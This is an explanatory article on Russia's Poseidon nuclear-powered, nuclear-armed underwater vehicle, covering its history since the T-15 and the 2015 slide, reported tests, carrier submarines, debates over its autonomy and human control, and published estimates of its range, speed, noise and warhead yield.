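# Russia's Poseidon torpedo and autonomous nuclear delivery systems

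## What is Poseidon, and why is it discussed as an autonomous weapon?

Poseidon is an uncrewed Russian underwater vehicle, about as long as a railway carriage, with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. After a crewed submarine releases it at sea, it would cross an ocean by itself and explode at an enemy coast or among enemy warships. Its earlier name was Status-6, and NATO calls it Kanyon.

Poseidon is 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres and a reported diving limit of 1,000 metres, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, a report for the Norwegian news site the Barents Observer. Most experts put the warhead's yield at about two megatons, according to Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a technical brief from the Hertie School in Berlin. That is more than a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and Lemmer does not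 rule out a larger yield. Russia has so far launched two submarines meant to carry Poseidon on operations, the converted *Belgorod* and the purpose-built *Khabarovsk*, each reportedly with room for six. Another submarine, *Sarov*, is the programme's main test vessel. Poseidon is not yet in service. In July 2026 President Vladimir Putin told sailors in St Petersburg that it was in its final stages and that Russia was moving towards putting it on combat duty, according to РИА Новости's *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026), a dispatch from the state news agency.

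Officials and journalists do not agree on what to call Poseidon. Putin, in the same remarks, said it was "in essence" an uncrewed underwater vehicle. Two days later, *DE* (2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета, called it a "robotic torpedo". The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of American nuclear policy, had already combined the two ideas in the phrase "undersea autonomous torpedo". A torpedo is ammunition, while an uncrewed vehicle is closer to a small ship, and much of the argument about Poseidon is about which of these it resembles.

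### Retaliation and control

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If a state can absorb the worst surprise attack and still do unbearable damage in return, nobody has much to gain by attacking it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 claim that the nuclear balance holds only while neither side could disarm the other by attacking first. Strategic stability is the broader condition where no nuclear state gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons.

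The largest nuclear powers have traditionally relied on three means of delivery: land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles, and bombers. Each has a different weakness. An enemy can locate missile silos years in advance. Submarines at sea are hard to find but also hard to communicate with. Bombers are slow, and vulnerable on the ground, but their crews can turn back. A disarming attack on a state that has all three is very difficult to plan.

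American missile defences could not stop a full-scale attack by hundreds of missiles, but a planner in Moscow might worry that an American first strike would destroy most of Russia's missiles and that interceptors would then stop the few that remained. Poseidon would avoid those defences by travelling underwater, and Russia gives this as the reason for building it.

Retaliation also requires positive control, the assurance that a nuclear weapon goes off whenever the proper authority orders it and never otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan called the tension between these two demands the "always-never dilemma" and thought that no organisation could fully satisfy both. An extra lock or code makes unauthorised use less likely, but it also makes authorised use less certain in the chaos after an attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to resolve the dilemma differently depending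 on how safe they feel. A government confident in its second strike has little reason to accept the risks of new automation, but one that fears being disarmed may accept a great deal of risk to make sure it can retaliate. Russian leaders have expressed that fear about American missile defences, so Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear weapon, drew attention from people who study automation as well as from naval analysts.

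### Launch platforms and delivery vehicles

A launch platform is the submarine, aircraft, silo or truck from which a nuclear weapon is launched. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries the warhead one way to the target. Historically, people have stayed aboard the platform or, for a silo, in a connected control centre, and nobody rides on the delivery vehicle. Once an intercontinental missile has left its silo, an automatic system steers it to a target that people assigned beforehand, using inertial sensors and sometimes sightings of the stars. Nuclear weapons have flown under automatic control for as long as there have been ballistic missiles, and people exercise control mainly before launch.

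The arrangement causes little unease partly because the time between launch and explosion is so short. Lemmer puts a missile's flight time from Russia to the United States at about 40 minutes. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, at a reported top speed of 70 knots, would need about 57 hours to reach New York from Bear Island, at the western edge of the Barents Sea. It would take longer if it slowed down to make less noise. A government could lose a war, win it or agree to a ceasefire while the warhead was still on its way.

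Bombers and missile submarines also carry nuclear weapons for long periods in the air or at sea, but their crews can receive a new order, notice a fault or physically disable the weapon. An uncrewed platform on patrol has no one aboard to do these things. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government that sent one out would in effect be leaving the decision to start a nuclear war to some mixture of a radio link and onboard software. Their argument is about recoverable craft such as armed drones, and Poseidon is not clearly one of these. Whether the argument also applies to Poseidon depends on what the vehicle can do between release and attack.

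Lemmer suggests that Poseidon might leave its submarine and head straight for a pre-programmed city with no further communication, like other delivery vehicles but with an unusually long journey. Or it might roam the oceans for months, in regular contact with Russian command, until ordered to attack. It would then be doing the job of a missile submarine without a crew. A reported seabed version, Skif, would wait in a container on the ocean floor, so no crewed submarine would need to be nearby when it launched.

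The number of orders also differs. For a ballistic missile, the order to launch is the order to strike. Horowitz and colleagues note that if a delivery vehicle can loiter before it receives permission to attack, its launch no longer means that an attack is under way. There would be one order to release it and, perhaps weeks later, another to strike. More autonomy therefore need not mean less human control. The roaming Poseidon needs far more capable automation than the pre-programmed one to navigate and stay hidden, yet a person would decide whether to strike much closer to the time of the explosion. With the pre-programmed version, people decide once, two days ahead, and may have no way to reconsider.

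### Autonomy as a property of functions

Autonomy here means that a machine performs a stated function without human input at the time, so it is more useful to ask which of Poseidon's functions are autonomous than whether the whole weapon is. A vehicle can keep its depth, regulate its reactor and follow a route without human input and without choosing its target or the moment of attack. Horowitz and colleagues also distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a person watches and can step in, from full autonomy, in which the machine runs unsupervised for a period. Because radio works badly under water, a deep-running vehicle would have to navigate unsupervised for long stretches, whatever its designers thought about machine decision-making.

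Perimeter, the Soviet system that outsiders nicknamed "Dead Hand", automated part of the process leading to a decision to retaliate, whereas Poseidon's automation, as far as anyone has shown, begins after someone has given the order. Former Soviet officers, whose accounts differ in detail, described a network of sensors that leaders would switch on in a crisis. If the sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, the system checked for a working link to the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between fifteen minutes and an hour, authority to launch ordinary missiles passed to duty officers in a bunker, who would still have had to act on it.

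Autonomous systems also differ in how their software works. Rule-based automation follows if-then instructions that engineers wrote in advance. It runs airliner autopilots and much of a nuclear power station, and nuclear forces have used it for decades. It is dependable in conditions its designers foresaw but can fail badly in others. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from data, so they can handle tasks such as sonar recognition that are hard to reduce to rules. However, an adversary can fool them with crafted inputs or corrupt their training data, and their designers may not be able to predict what they have learned.

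Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and that cautious bureaucracies would be slow to try. Seven years of rapid progress have weakened the point about immaturity, but probably not the point about caution as much. Poseidon is also an old design by the standards of the field. Construction of *Khabarovsk* began in July 2014, before most of the advances people now associate with AI. Russia could have added newer software to the vehicle since, but the word "autonomous" is not evidence that it did. Horowitz and colleagues use the word for rule-based systems unless they say otherwise.

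### Two claims about Poseidon

Poseidon would steer itself for days with nobody aboard, in a war that had perhaps already killed the people who sent it. Nilsen describes it as a second-strike weapon, for use after the first exchange of warheads. These facts lend some plausibility to the common claim that Poseidon takes autonomy further into nuclear retaliation than any other weapon has. But missiles have steered themselves since the 1950s, so the claim means little unless Poseidon would also make a judgement that people used to make in retaliation (whether to strike, when, or at what). Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that it could select its own target. They could report only a Russian article suggesting that it might use AI to evade submarine hunters. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputed that, expecting Poseidon to take a simple route because simple routes are reliable.

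The opposing claim is that Poseidon is only a very large torpedo, and history gives this some support. Lemmer writes that the Soviet Union designed a battery-powered nuclear torpedo, the T-15, to attack American naval bases, but never deployed it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov had the idea of a reactor-driven version in the 1960s, and by his own account the naval leadership turned it down. So the basic concept did not depend on modern computing. But a torpedo ordinarily runs for minutes towards a target its crew has already chosen. If Poseidon can lie in wait or take instructions on the way, it resembles a torpedo only in shape.

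Both claims therefore depend largely on whether Poseidon can wait after release and whether it can receive orders while waiting. Public information is scarcest on these two points.

### What the evidence rests on

The strongest evidence about Poseidon is physical. The torpedo is far too big for an ordinary torpedo tube, so Russia has had to build or modify submarines for it, along with support ships and shore facilities. According to Lemmer, analysts regard this infrastructure as the clearest sign that the programme is real, and satellite images from August 2021 showed Poseidon launch tubes at the Severodvinsk naval base. Such images are good evidence of size, numbers and location, but they reveal almost nothing about software, and the question of autonomy depends on the software.

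Russian official statements need more care, because a deterrent depends on what the other side believes about it. Even Poseidon's first public appearance, when a page of plans was shown on Russian television in 2015, was what Lemmer calls a seemingly orchestrated accident. Statements deserve more trust when they concede something, as Putin did in July 2026 by acknowledging that the work was unfinished, and when they can be checked against other facts. On the day of Putin's remarks, *Главком ВМФ подтвердил наличие на флоте носителя беспилотников "Посейдон"* (Мамров, 2026), published on the state broadcaster's website, quoted the navy's commander, Alexander Moiseev, as saying that the fleet already had a carrier for Poseidon. *Khabarovsk* did not put to sea until three weeks later, so Moiseev most likely meant *Belgorod*, and the statement holds up. The same article gives Poseidon a speed of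 up to 200 kilometres an hour, but this figure deserves less trust than Moiseev's remark because it is attributed only to unspecified "available data". Lemmer's estimate is 70 knots, or about 130 kilometres an hour.

Russian military blogs sometimes report events before the authorities do. They reported *Khabarovsk*'s first voyage on 17 August 2026, and Nilsen, who relayed the news, noted that neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything official. Blogs are reasonable sources for a submarine's departure, which bystanders can see and photograph, but much poorer sources for what is inside the hull.

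Commentary in the Russian press is weaker evidence still, though it includes some of the boldest claims about autonomy. *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (Lenta.ru, 2026) reports the military commentator Dmitry Boltenkov's remarks to the newspaper Izvestia that Poseidon could lie motionless somewhere in the ocean on combat duty and then "come to life" on a signal. Proof of this would largely settle what kind of weapon Poseidon is, but the report cites no document, test or official in support. Boltenkov also claims that Poseidon could send the most developed countries back to the Stone Age. His remarks are evidence that the idea of a waiting Poseidon circulates in Russia, but not that Russia has built one.

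Western intelligence services can detect things that nobody else can, but their findings usually reach the public as a sentence or two in a news story, without the underlying data. Lemmer, for example, cites American intelligence that Poseidon had undergone at least eleven trials by 2019 and was expected to enter service in 2027. Outsiders can do little to check such figures except compare them with later events.

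Independent analysts are the most careful about uncertainty, but they share a source for some details. Horowitz and colleagues rely on Sutton's website, Covert Shores, for their account of the seabed launcher and for the distances they use to calculate travel times. Lemmer relies on it for the submarines, the support ships and Skif. When these works agree on a detail, they may be repeating a single observer. Neither Horowitz and colleagues nor Lemmer answers whether Poseidon can receive an order after launch. Horowitz and colleagues write "if", and Lemmer lists recall among the open questions.

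## What has Russia built and tested?

### The Soviet forerunner and the 2015 slide

Stalin approved the T-15, a giant battery-powered torpedo, when the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons but no way to deliver them to American territory. It was to weigh 40 tonnes and travel 30 kilometres from a specially built submarine to a naval base such as Pearl Harbor or Gibraltar, according to *Russia's Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)* (2018), a bulletin from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM). The naval command rejected it in 1954 because it preferred submarines with many ordinary torpedoes or with ballistic missiles. In 1961 Sakharov proposed a reactor-driven version with a 100-megaton warhead. Naval commanders rejected that too, because they already had their first missile submarines and missiles would almost certainly have destroyed the enemy's naval bases before any torpedo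 arrived. The navy's two rejections gave later analysts a reason for doubt when the idea came back.

The idea of a nuclear torpedo came back on 10 November 2015, when the state-run Channel One broadcast a meeting between Putin and senior officers. A cameraman filmed over one officer's shoulder, and viewers could read a page describing a torpedo called Status-6. According to the page, it was meant to destroy economically important sites on an enemy's coast and contaminate wide areas so badly that nobody could use them for a long time. The Kremlin called the broadcast an accidental disclosure of state secrets.

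Brookings, a research institute in Washington, rejected that explanation eight days later in a commentary entitled *Russia's perhaps-not-real super torpedo*. The Kremlin scripts Putin's televised events carefully. Even if a cameraman had dared to film a secret document, his producer would have called someone in authority before airing it. At about the same point, the broadcast also included Putin's remark that Russia would develop strike weapons able to overcome any missile defence, which was the torpedo's purpose. PISM adds that government-controlled media went on discussing Status-6 afterwards, with simulated images of an enormous warhead, which a government that regretted the leak would be unlikely to have allowed. Nobody has produced an instruction to show the page, but how Russian state television works gives strong grounds for inferring that the leak was deliberate.

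Moscow staged the leak because it wanted foreigners, and perhaps Russian viewers even more, to believe in the torpedo, but the torpedo could still have been real. The Pentagon had leaked word of the same project to the press, under the name Kanyon, before the slide appeared. This is better evidence on whether the torpedo existed, because it means American officials had another source, although Russia could in principle have planted that one too.

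### Reported tests before 2025

In December 2016 the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, cited unnamed Pentagon officials as saying that American intelligence had detected a launch from the test submarine *Sarov* on 27 November. The report fits *Sarov*'s known role in the programme, but outsiders cannot check it, and a launch alone reveals little about how much of the vehicle worked.

Putin presented the weapon publicly in March 2018, along with several others, in his annual address to parliament. He said that its power unit had completed a long series of trials the previous December and that the weapon could also attack aircraft carrier groups. That summer the Russian authorities renamed it Poseidon, announced that initial tests had begun and released a video. PISM describes the object in the video as a prototype "or its mock-up", and the pictures alone could not establish which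 it was. In February 2019 the defence ministry released footage that it presented as an underwater launch. Such footage can show that an object of roughly the right shape left a submarine, but not whether it contained a reactor or what happened once it was out of view.

American intelligence had counted at least eleven trials by then, which suggests a serious engineering effort but does not show how the trials went. In January 2023 the Russian state news agency TASS, citing a single unnamed source, reported that manufacturers had completed a first batch of Poseidons and that *Belgorod* would soon receive them. Officials did not confirm the report. It may be accurate about the manufacturing, since a test programme needs several vehicles. But it encouraged people to think that Russia had a finished weapon at the start of 2023, which Putin's own later account makes very unlikely.

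### The test of October 2025

On 29 October 2025 Putin told wounded soldiers at a Moscow military hospital that Russia had carried out "one more test" of Poseidon the day before. He called it "a huge success", according to TASS's *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers' heroism* (2025). For the first time, he said, the navy had launched the vehicle from a submarine with its booster motor and then started its nuclear power plant, which powered the vehicle "for a certain period of time".

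English versions of the last part differ slightly. Nilsen writes only that the vehicle operated for a time, while Liang and Karamitsu (2025) write in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*, a news report for the Arms Control Association in Washington, that the reactor propelled it. Newsday, an American newspaper, also reported that Poseidon had travelled on nuclear power for the first time. The most natural reading is that the booster pushed the vehicle clear of the submarine and the reactor then drove it for an unstated time, possibly minutes or many hours.

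Putin did not say where the trial took place or give any other details, according to Newsday. He gave no distance, speed or depth for the run, and did not say how the vehicle was guided or whether anyone could communicate with it. Nor did he mention a test of the warhead. He boasted that nothing in the world matched Poseidon for speed and depth and that no existing method could intercept it, but he was describing the design in general and gave no measurements from the trial. The lack of detail is more noticeable because Russia's top general had just given both a distance and a duration for that month's test of Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile.

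The whole account depends on Putin's word. His central claim is that a submarine-launched Poseidon first ran on its reactor in October 2025. This is fairly believable because it amounts to an awkward admission that none had done so in the 2016 launch, in the 2019 footage or in any other submarine launch over the previous decade. The reactor could still have run earlier on a test stand, as Putin's 2018 claim implies, or in a vehicle released from a surface ship. Nilsen reports that surface vessels as well as *Belgorod* have carried Poseidon into open Arctic waters for testing.

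On the most generous reading, Russia has shown that the launch sequence works and that the reactor can start at sea. It has not shown publicly that Poseidon can cross an ocean, find a target or receive an order on the way. On the day of the announcement, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, described Poseidon's adoption for combat duty as a future event that "will mark" a new stage in Russia's security, according to TASS's *Poseidon vehicle tests, Eurasia's security* (2025).

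### Submarines, bases and numbers

The submarines are easier to document than the weapon. *Belgorod* began as a cruise-missile submarine of the Soviet-designed type that NATO calls Oscar II. According to a July 2026 article in Military Watch Magazine, an online defence publication, translated by the Russian site InoSMI, shipbuilders reworked and lengthened it to about 184 metres, making it the longest submarine ever built, and it entered service in 2022. Besides its Poseidon role, analysts believe that it serves the Main Directorate of Deep-Sea Research, a secretive branch of the defence ministry with craft that can work on cables and sensors on the ocean floor. Doing both jobs would mean that it could not always be available for either. Military Watch Magazine regards it as a stopgap for the Poseidon role.

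*Khabarovsk* is the first submarine Russia has designed from the start for Poseidon. Its hull derives from the Borei class, Russia's current ballistic-missile submarines, but is much shorter because it has no missile section. The Sevmash shipyard in Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, began building it in July 2014 and was due to deliver it to the navy in 2020. Nobody has publicly explained the delay. Sevmash launched the submarine on 1 November 2025, four days after the reactor test.

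The submarine first put to sea on 17 August 2026, for trials in the White Sea. Military blogs broke the news, and BlackSeaNews, a Ukrainian site, attributed the same report to the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, a Moscow defence think tank. It is unclear whether the centre had its own information or had read the blogs, but a photograph of the submarine leaving harbour also circulated on social media, so there is little reason to doubt the voyage happened.

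A second boat of the class, *Orenburg*, has been under construction since 2025 and should go to the Northern Fleet, whose bases are on the Barents Sea. Nilsen counts three submarines in the class, but nobody outside the programme knows whether work on the third has begun. *Khabarovsk* will go to the Pacific Fleet, where Russia is still building a dedicated facility for Poseidon. The timetable depends partly on this facility because an ordinary torpedo depot could not load, store or maintain weapons of this size. A special port installation in Severodvinsk already supports the tests.

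Russia is usually reported to be planning about 30 Poseidons on four submarines, divided between the Northern and Pacific fleets. Aris (2026), in *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs*, an article for the business news service bne IntelliNews, credits the figure to the US Naval Institute, a professional association. In January 2019, an unnamed source gave TASS a similar figure of 32, with eight on each submarine. Four submarines is plausible, since *Belgorod* and three *Khabarovsk*-class boats would make up that total. The number of weapons fits less well, because each submarine is currently estimated to have room for six. Four would carry 24, and the rest would have to be spares or test vehicles. The figure of 30 is best understood as an old planning number rather than a count of existing weapons.

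### Hoax, cover story or weapon?

Three years after the slide, PISM found that experts in NATO countries were still divided over whether Poseidon was real. Russian émigré specialists and many analysts of Russian politics thought it was disinformation aimed at Western governments and the Russian public. They pointed to the staged leak, shrinking budgets for costly weapons and the Kremlin's increasingly frequent nuclear threats. Brookings had raised practical doubts in 2015. It questioned why Russia would want a very noisy torpedo that took well over a day to reach America, and suggested that Russian commanders, who tend to be cautious with nuclear arms, might not like an unmanned one roaming the ocean. Brookings did not call the weapon a fake, however, because the Soviet Union and Russia had built other bizarre devices.

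Some American and Polish experts suspected instead that Poseidon was a cover for another secret project, perhaps a missile launched from the ocean floor or an unmanned craft that hunts submarines. Their main evidence was that the vessels assigned to Poseidon belonged to a unit that tests new underwater equipment, gathers intelligence and interferes with undersea cables.

Soviet weapons displays had misled Western observers before. At an air parade over Moscow in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same group of M-4 bombers past several times, and NATO attachés concluded that the aircraft was already in standard service. In 1965, Western observers mistook mock-ups of the GR-1 missile for a real weapon. American intelligence needed time and other sources to correct both mistakes.

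But those deceptions were cheap. To keep up a hoax about Poseidon, Russia would have had to spend twelve years building *Khabarovsk*, start *Orenburg*, rebuild *Belgorod* and construct shore facilities at opposite ends of the country. Work on *Khabarovsk* also began sixteen months before the slide appeared on television, when there was no public story to support. The long delays look more like a difficult engineering project than a publicity campaign, because a propagandist could have announced well before 2025 that the reactor had worked.

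The evidence has also weakened the idea of a cover story, though less completely. *Belgorod*'s two roles explain why a submarine with Poseidon launchers would belong to a seabed-warfare unit, so that link no longer suggests that the torpedo is fictional. *Khabarovsk* is stronger evidence against a cover story because Russia designed it around the weapon. Even so, a compartment big enough for Poseidon could hold other large underwater vehicles, and Skif, the reported seabed version of Poseidon, resembles the seabed missile that some experts suspected. In 2018, PISM judged that Russia was very probably developing the technology and was also using the project as propaganda. Evidence since then has strengthened the case that the technology is being developed, and has not weakened the case that Russia uses it as propaganda.

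### Is Poseidon in service?

In Russian usage, a weapon is on "combat duty" when it stands ready, with a trained crew, to fire on order. Before that, the shipyard must launch the new submarine, test it at sea and deliver it to the navy, and the weapon must pass its own tests and be formally accepted. Most 2026 reports that Poseidon was already deployed confused one of these stages with another.

Aris used the word "deploys" in a headline on 13 May, but the only evidence in the article was the launch of *Khabarovsk* and the October 2025 test. The submarine had been afloat since the previous November and did not leave harbour under its own power until three months after the article's date. Aris also described New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, as about to expire, although it had expired in February, so some of the text was evidently written earlier.

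Military Watch Magazine's article appeared in Russian on 27 July under the headline that a new nuclear drone had gone on combat duty. The only new fact behind it was Admiral Moiseev's statement on 26 July that the navy had a carrier. He did not say that the carrier had Poseidons aboard or that they were ready for use. RIA Novosti reported the same day that Putin had acknowledged the work was unfinished, which also contradicts the headline.

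In August, Deita.ru, a news site in the Russian Far East, reported that *Khabarovsk* had sailed with Poseidons on board. That would be unusual for a first outing, when a shipyard's crew normally checks that the reactor, steering and diving systems work. There is no reason to load nuclear weapons before tests have shown that the submarine can dive and surface safely. Nilsen, writing the day before, mentioned no weapons aboard.

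By late October, even enthusiastic Russian commentators still described Poseidon's entry into service as a future event. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix, the military expert Dmitry Kornev told Izvestia that tests were continuing, probably from *Belgorod*, which would most likely complete the full programme before the navy's combat units received the weapon. Phoenix also gave one to two years as a possible time for *Khabarovsk*'s delivery and said Russia would probably need more submarines like it to keep at least one always on duty at sea. Specialists consulted by Izvestia expected the first Poseidons to go on combat duty by the end of the 2020s, Lenta.ru reported. A day later Vladimir Maltsev, head of a civic group that supports the Russian navy, told a maritime forum in Moscow that *Khabarovsk* would join the fleet soon. Sputnik, the state news agency that carried his remarks,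 still described Poseidon's combat duty as a goal.

The evidence therefore suggests that Poseidon is in late-stage testing. The navy has one converted submarine that can launch it, and one purpose-built submarine is on trials. The weapons Putin presented in 2018 were supposed to enter service by 2027, which was also the American estimate for Poseidon. If *Khabarovsk* takes another one or two years and then has to move to an unfinished Pacific base, Russia could meet that date only with *Belgorod*. In an emergency, Russia might load trial vehicles onto *Belgorod* sooner, but Putin has not disclosed enough for anyone outside the programme to tell how far they would travel.

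## How would it travel, and what damage could it do?

### Range and depth

An ordinary torpedo runs out of energy within tens of kilometres because it has to carry either batteries or both fuel and the oxygen to burn it. A reactor needs no oxygen, and splitting a kilogram of uranium releases nearly two million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of diesel. Hruby (2019) reports in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, a technical review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that engineers have made significant advances with compact reactors of 1 to 20 megawatts. A 20-megawatt reactor running at full power for 57 hours, the time Horowitz and colleagues calculated for a voyage to New York, would split only about 50 grams of uranium, although it would have to contain far more to run at all. Fuel would therefore not limit the range, so the difference between the 10,000 kilometres on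 the 2015 slide and Lemmer's "practically unlimited" hardly matters.

Reliability is a tighter limit, because the reactor, turbine and steering would have to work for days with nobody there to repair them, and Russia has not shown that they can. In January 2023 TASS reported "throw tests" of Poseidon mock-ups from *Belgorod*. These tests probably only ejected the mock-ups, without starting a reactor, according to *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims*, an article on the American defence news site TWZ. According to Hruby, Russian media reported in December 2018 that engineers were already testing the reactor at sea inside a working vehicle. If Putin's 2025 account is right, that vehicle was not launched from a submarine.

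Hruby considers the diving depth of 1,000 metres the most credible of the slide's original figures, and it is the one that later reports have left unchanged. Water pressure at that depth is about a hundred times air pressure at sea level. A narrow hull can withstand it with thinner walls than a wide one, and Poseidon is only about two metres across, so it could plausibly dive deeper than most crewed submarines. It could use its full depth in mid-ocean, but not at the start of a voyage from the Barents Sea, which averages only about 230 metres deep, or on the final approach to a target such as New York, where the seabed is shallower still for well over a hundred kilometres from the shore.

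### How fast is it?

The slide gave a speed of 100 knots, or 185 kilometres an hour. In 2018 Russian media began to report 60 to 70 knots, which Hruby thinks reflected a maturing design. In *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, on Covert Shores, Sutton found 100 knots too fast and 70 more plausible, though elsewhere he has called 60 more realistic. Lemmer also uses 70. The 70-knot figure appeared first in the Russian press, and Western analysts judged it believable without publishing any measurement of their own, so it is not the independent estimate people often describe. The Chinese news site Phoenix, drawing on Izvestia, still gave 60 to 70 knots in October 2026.

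An American press report from January 2018 gave a lower figure of about 56 knots and credited it to the Pentagon. The estimate is hard to trace because the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, published a few weeks later, mentions the weapon but gives no speed. Even 56 knots would be very fast under water. Lemmer puts American Virginia-class submarines at around 25 knots and conventional torpedoes at 50.

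One reason to doubt a speed of 100 knots is that the power a vehicle needs under water grows roughly with the cube of its speed. Drag grows with the square of speed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Supercavitating Torpedoes*, and the power needed is drag multiplied by speed. The same hull would need nearly three times as much power at 100 knots as at 70. At 20 knots, it would need only about 2% of the power it needs at 70.

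One way round this problem is supercavitation, in which a vehicle releases gas at its nose and travels inside the resulting bubble. Most of the hull then touches gas, which is much less dense than water and causes far less drag. The Soviet Shkval torpedo reached about 200 knots this way, but only for about six nautical miles, or less than two minutes. In January 2019 Russian media reported that Poseidon would use a bubble of vapour to exceed 200 kilometres an hour. Their source was an unnamed person in the defence industry, according to Altair's *Ujawniono parametry Posejdona* (2019), a Polish news report. The Russian state broadcaster's website still listed the same speed in July 2026.

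The pictures Russia has released make it very unlikely that Poseidon supercavitates, or travels inside a bubble of gas. They show a pump-jet at its tail, a rotor inside a duct that draws in water and pushes it out behind. Inside a bubble, the pump-jet would have no water to push. Sutton makes this point in Covert Shores' *Russian super weapon wrongly reported as Supercavitating* and notes that the vehicle would need a rocket motor instead. He adds that the fins look too short to reach through the wall of a bubble and steer, and that the nose is too blunt and has no gas generators. Depth would make supercavitation harder still, since filling a bubble at 1,000 metres takes about a hundred times as much gas as filling one of the same size near the surface. Russia could have changed the design since, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

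### How long would the voyage take?

Brookings calculated in 2015 that Poseidon would need about 40 hours at 100 knots to reach the American east coast from north of the Kola Peninsula, in Russia's far north-west. That implies a distance of about 4,000 nautical miles, the same as Horowitz and colleagues used for the voyage from Bear Island. A submarine could shorten the trip by releasing Poseidon in the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. From there, a deep-water route to New York with some allowance for detours is about 2,900 nautical miles, and the most direct sea route is about 500 nautical miles shorter.

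| Speed | Basis for the speed | Denmark Strait to New York | Barents Sea to New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 knots | 2015 slide | 29 hours | 40 hours |
| 70 knots | Russian media from 2018; accepted by Sutton and Lemmer | 41 hours | 57 hours |
| 56 knots | Press report crediting the Pentagon | 52 hours | 71 hours |
| 20 knots | Chosen here to illustrate a quiet crossing | 6 days | just over 8 days |

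Starting from the Denmark Strait would save 16 hours at 70 knots, but the carrier submarine would first have to sail much further from Russia. According to Brookings, the main benefit of Poseidon's long range is that the submarine can stay close to home, where NATO is less likely to find it.

Crossing times based on Poseidon's top speed may be too short. Michael Petersen of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, expects it to travel much more slowly than the published figures, both to stay hidden and to keep communication links open, according to the Washington Post's *What to know about Poseidon, Russia’s new super torpedo* (2025). He did not give a speed. If he is right, a crossing would take most of a week or longer, and the war might be over before the torpedo arrived.

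### Speed against silence

A moving submarine's noise comes from its vibrating hull, its machinery, its propeller and the water flowing past it. In *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the Russian arms control researcher Eugene Miasnikov explains that which source matters most depends on speed, depth and the frequency of the sound. Total noise generally increases with speed. In 2018 Putin described Russia's new underwater vehicles as quiet and several times faster than submarines. Poseidon could be capable of both, but it is unlikely to be quiet while travelling that fast. Hruby expects it to be noisy and detectable at high speed even if its quieting technology works, but still hard to stop because of its speed and depth.

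The most widely repeated detection figures come from an article that the Russian defence news site VPK.name carried in December 2015, a month after the slide appeared. They are calculations of how far away the sonar of a Virginia-class submarine could hear Poseidon:

| Poseidon's speed | Calculated detection range |
|---|---|
| 37 km/h (20 knots) | 1.7 km |
| 55 km/h (30 knots) | 3 km |
| 74 km/h (40 knots) | 29 km |
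| 93 km/h (50 knots) | 43 km |

Later accounts credit the work to unnamed Russian designers. If that is right, they may have known more about the weapon than outsiders did, but they also had an interest in making it look hard to find.

The general pattern is believable, but the exact numbers are doubtful. The calculated detection range grows almost tenfold between 55 and 74 kilometres an hour. If sound spreads out evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of distance, so Poseidon would have to become about a hundred times louder for a speed increase of only a third. This could happen if bubbles began to form and collapse around the pump-jet's blades, which is very noisy. But high pressure suppresses such bubbles, so a result for shallow water might not hold at a depth of 1,000 metres. Nobody has published a measurement of Poseidon's noise, and the performance of American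 sonar is secret. The calculations also stop at 50 knots (93 kilometres an hour), below every top speed claimed for the weapon.

Detection distance also varies widely with conditions at sea, even within one region, because background noise and the way sound travels both change, according to a Russian study of submarine detection on armscontrol.ru. The study could account for how often different winds blow, but it had no statistics on how much sound the water loses under different conditions. *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea* (Miasnikov 1994), an earlier work on crewed submarines, estimated only the upper limits of detection range. A single figure such as 1.7 kilometres is much more precise than the available information allows.

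If the figures are even roughly right, Poseidon could cross the ocean in two or three days, relying on speed and depth to survive while NATO navies tracked it for much of the way. It could instead travel slowly for a week or more, relying on not being heard. It could also move slowly for most of the route and sprint at the end, but no Russian official has described such a plan.

### Two megatons or a hundred?

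Early reports said Poseidon carried a warhead of 50 to 100 megatons. According to Covert Shores, when the slide appeared, analysts compared the weapon with the Soviet T-15, and Russian media wrote of a 100-megaton "cobalt bomb", a device meant to leave long-lasting contamination. The Russian media cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who died in 1964 and could not have known about Poseidon. Western outlets repeated the figure, as did Covert Shores, with caveats. The figure has persisted, appearing in the headline of a Ukrainian news article, Euromaidan Press' *Russia tests 100-megaton Poseidon torpedo capable of radioactive tsunami*.

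Russian media switched to two megatons in 2018, and Hruby checked both figures against the slide, which shows a cylindrical warhead space 1.5 metres wide and 4 metres long. The Soviet Tsar Bomba, the most powerful bomb ever tested, had a yield of about 50 megatons and was 2.1 metres wide and 8 metres long, about four times the volume of that space. Hruby concludes that two megatons is more likely than 50 or 100. The comparison is good evidence against 100 megatons but weaker evidence for two, because the American B41 bomb of the 1960s had a yield of about 25 megatons and would have fitted into the same space. The evidence for two megatons is still mainly Russian press reports.

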